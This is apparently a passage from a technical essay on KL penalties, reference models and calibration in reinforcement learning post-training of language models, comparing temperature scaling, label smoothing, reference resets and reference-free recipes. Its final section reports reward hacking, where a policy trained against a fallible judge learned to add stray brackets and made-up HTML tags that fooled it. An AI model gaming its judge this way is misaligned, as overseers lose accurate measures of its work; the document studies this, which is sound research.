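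Putting the softened reference into the training objective shows how little a single temperature adds. Apart from a constant, the objective becomes

E[r] − (β/T) · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) + β(1 − 1/T) · H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy's answers. Softening with T = 2 at β = 0.2 is therefore the same as keeping the original reference, halving β to 0.1 and adding a bonus of 0.1 for each nat of entropy. A developer could do that without touching the reference. A separate temperature for each subject is more useful, because it amounts to a separate β for each, and a model may be overconfident about medicine but not about arithmetic.

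A temperature of about 2.2 calibrates the 88/12 reference by lowering its confidence from 0.997 to 0.88. With a perfect judge at β = 0.2, the trained policy gets 98 questions right, compared with 90 without calibration. But if the judge rewards a false answer on 20 questions, unrelated to the reference's errors, calibration lowers the policy's score from 87 to 81. Again, calibration helps only if the judge is more accurate than the reference.

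### Borrowing the base model's confidence

Developers normally choose the temperature T by minimizing the log loss on questions with known answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the base model's probabilities instead of known answers. It picks the T that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to them, using only the questions on which both models choose the same answer.

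When the two models disagree, the base model's confidence applies to its own answer, but the post-trained model's answer is right more often. Matching that confidence would therefore make the post-trained model underconfident. If the base model gives the post-trained model's choice less probability than an equal split among the options would, the best temperature for that question is infinite.

On MMLU, the method reduced the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 0.237 to 0.086, compared with 0.097 for temperature scaling on a small set of labelled questions. The base model can come from a different family. With Gemma-3-12B as the guide, GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions fell from 0.212 to 0.070. On the same questions, before any correction, a version of Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.149 after supervised fine-tuning alone, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after further reinforcement learning, which supports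 using a supervised model as the anchor.

The results on TruthfulQA are less encouraging than the fall in ECE suggests.

| Post-trained model | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.299 | 0.062 | 0.348 | 0.253 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.472 | 0.254 | 0.479 | 0.331 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.310 | 0.052 | 0.359 | 0.252 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.462 | 0.175 | 0.464 | 0.277 |
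| Llama-3-8B | 0.376 | 0.112 | 0.391 | 0.271 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.425 | 0.170 | 0.430 | 0.278 |

A model that assigned 50% confidence to every answer would have a Brier score of 0.25, and all six models score slightly worse even after calibration. The method removed a lot of false confidence, but the calibrated confidence scores were no more useful than a coin flip for judging which answers were true.

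Luo and colleagues also asked each model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the model's confidence. The KL penalty instead uses the probability of the answer itself.

The base model can also share the misconception. In the earlier seasons example, post-training lowered the probability of tilt from 0.1 to 0.00075. Both models choose distance, so the method would use this question. A temperature of about 3.3 matches the base model here and reduces the KL divergence for always answering tilt from 7.20 to 2.30 nats. This removes the confidence added in post-training but keeps the confidence that came from the documents.

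### Label smoothing

A developer can also prevent some of the overconfidence by using label smoothing when training the reference model. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give each next token of the example response a probability of 1. Label smoothing takes a small share of that probability, often 10%, and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned three base models on three instruction datasets, with and without 10% label smoothing. Smoothing lowered ECE on MMLU in all nine comparisons and changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. On the Tulu 3 data, ECE fell from 0.096 to 0.028 for Mistral-7B, from 0.050 to 0.012 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.341 to 0.020 for Gemma-2-2B. Smoothing helped much less in Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.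 Huang and colleagues explain that a small network with a large vocabulary cannot easily become overconfident, so smoothing has little to correct.

Smoothing over four answers would limit a misconception in the training data to a probability of 0.925 and leave 0.025 for the true answer, a negative log-probability of 3.69 nats. But a language model's smoothing is spread over its whole vocabulary, which for Gemma-2-2B is 256,000 tokens. Each token other than the label then gets a target of only 0.0000004, or 14.8 nats. The multiple-choice results therefore don't show that smoothing leaves much probability for a true answer the model has to write out itself.

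### Replacing the reference during training

A reference reset makes the current policy the new reference, and training continues from there. Each complete round multiplies the odds on the true answer by exp(margin/β). After i rounds, the result is the same as one round with a penalty of β/i, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

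The table gives the probability of the true answer at β = 0.2.

| Reference and judge | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently mistaken reference, perfect judge | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Uncertain reference, perfect judge | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.9999 |
| Confidently right reference, judge rewards one false answer | 0.997 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

Two rounds are enough to correct the misconception, but also to lose a correct answer that the penalty preserved in the first round. With the judge who prefers the truth only 60% of the time, the probability of the true answer takes seven rounds to rise from 0.001 to above one half. If the judge prefers the misconception, every reset makes the error worse.

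Resets therefore limit how fast the policy moves but not how far it can go. They also don't help when a true answer is never sampled, since the new reference will give it no more probability than the old one did. Reinforcement learning can also raise a model's confidence in its wrong answers, so the new reference may be more confidently mistaken than the old one on questions where the judge's scores did not correct the error.

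The best-known use of resets is in ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning). According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ProRL's developers added resets because training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps, when the accumulated KL divergence starts to dominate the objective.

*Scaling Up RL*, a related NVIDIA report by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), gives the same reason for resetting the reference. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in eight successive runs on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and reset the reference when scores on held-out problems fell or stopped improving. They write that a static reference can restrict learning by "penalizing beneficial divergence from the base model", which is close to the claim about mistaken references.

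Their evidence for this is indirect. When they simply extended the first run, scores on programming problems dropped sharply, and training recovered after a reset. But each reset also cleared the optimizer's internal state, and later runs changed the data, the reward and the number of samples, so the new reference may not have caused the recovery. Their β was only 0.0001, far too small to stop the policy from correcting a single misconception. However, the penalty could add up over thousands of tokens, or become large when the policy gives almost no probability to a token that the reference favours, because their KL estimate grows very quickly in that case.

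Ackermann and colleagues directly compared resets with a smaller β. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a smaller reward model to provide the reward and a large one to judge quality. Resets raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter model, and no fixed β did as well. The gain was large for three of the four models they tried and absent for the fourth. On a second task, following general instructions, resets did about as well as an ordinary penalty.

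If training always reached the optimal policy, a smaller β would have matched the resets. The difference must therefore come from the path that training takes. Ackermann and colleagues argue that long rounds with resets steer the policy towards regions where small changes to its weights hardly affect the reward and the reward model is more accurate. This explanation does not involve the reference's knowledge.

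Other methods move the anchor more smoothly. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a running average of the policy's recent weights as the reference. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which rewards shorter reasoning, updates the reference at fixed intervals so that the policy can't suddenly learn to stop reasoning too early.

### Training without a reference

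Many open recipes set β to 0, including the influential *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, which trained a 32-billion-parameter base model to solve competition mathematics. *DAPO* argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model that learns long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 30% with ordinary GRPO to 50% with the full recipe. The paper divides this gain among five other changes and does not measure the effect of removing the penalty.

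Later recipes give a variety of reasons:

- *UloRL* (2025), a method for very long outputs, simply follows *DAPO*.
- *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics, dropped the reference because two models did not fit into the memory of its two GPUs.
- The GLM-5 team removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", Lambert reports, and Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a penalty nor a reference.
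- For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-developers found that a small penalty made collapses in training less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out.

None of these developers mentions misconceptions. They wanted faster training, higher scores or more free memory, mostly on tasks where a program checks the result. Their choice is consistent with the claim that a fixed reference can hold back a better policy, but it is equally consistent with the penalty slowing all learning slightly. On some tasks the penalty barely matters. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 53.4% on five mathematics benchmarks with the penalty and 54.0% without it.

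*Scaling Up RL* kept a small KL penalty because it helped prevent the policy's answers from becoming too uniform. The paper argues that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to base models without fine-tuning, while its own training started from a model that could already reason well.

Without a KL penalty, the policy can drift far from its starting model. Lambert describes training the base model OLMo-2-7B with GRPO and β = 0 for about a million episodes. The reward climbed while the KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated, which he calls a healthy shape. The KL divergence combines every kind of change, so it can't show whether the model corrected any false beliefs.

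Most of these recipes still limit each update. *DAPO* compares the policy with the version that produced the latest samples, and stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by 28%. Newer methods that Lambert describes ignore tokens on which the two versions differ too much. These limits are relative to a recent copy of the policy, so they don't keep the policy near the original model.

Training without a reference can still be slow to correct a confident error. If an answer is a single token whose probability can rise by at most 28% of its current value per round of sampling, a true answer needs about 26 rounds to rise from 0.001 to above one half, but only three from 0.25. *DAPO* raised the limit to 28% from the usual 20% because the lower limit held back improbable tokens most. It also discards any question on which all 16 samples are wrong, which happens 98% of the time when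 the true answer starts at a probability of 0.001.

### Dropping the penalty when the judge can be fooled

Ackermann and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics with and without a penalty. The reward came from either a rule that checks the final answer or a small language model acting as judge, which saw the correct answer but could still be fooled. They also tested gradient regularization, which penalizes steep gradients of the reward and uses no reference. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems.

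| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Dropping the penalty was harmless or helpful with the rule, but with the judge, the larger model's accuracy collapsed without a penalty, in what appears to be a single run. In the runs examined, the policy had learned to add extra brackets and made-up HTML tags that confused the judge. The success of recipes without a penalty is therefore weak evidence of how they would do on questions that only a fallible judge can score, where a reference's misconceptions matter most.

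Gradient regularization did best in every row, and it adds no penalty for contradicting a reference's false belief. It works when a small change to the answer removes the reward the judge gave by mistake. Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularization could favour a wrong answer if a broad range of similar answers also gets a high reward. A popular misconception might be such a case, because a judge who believes that summer comes from being closer to the Sun will probably reward that answer in almost any wording.
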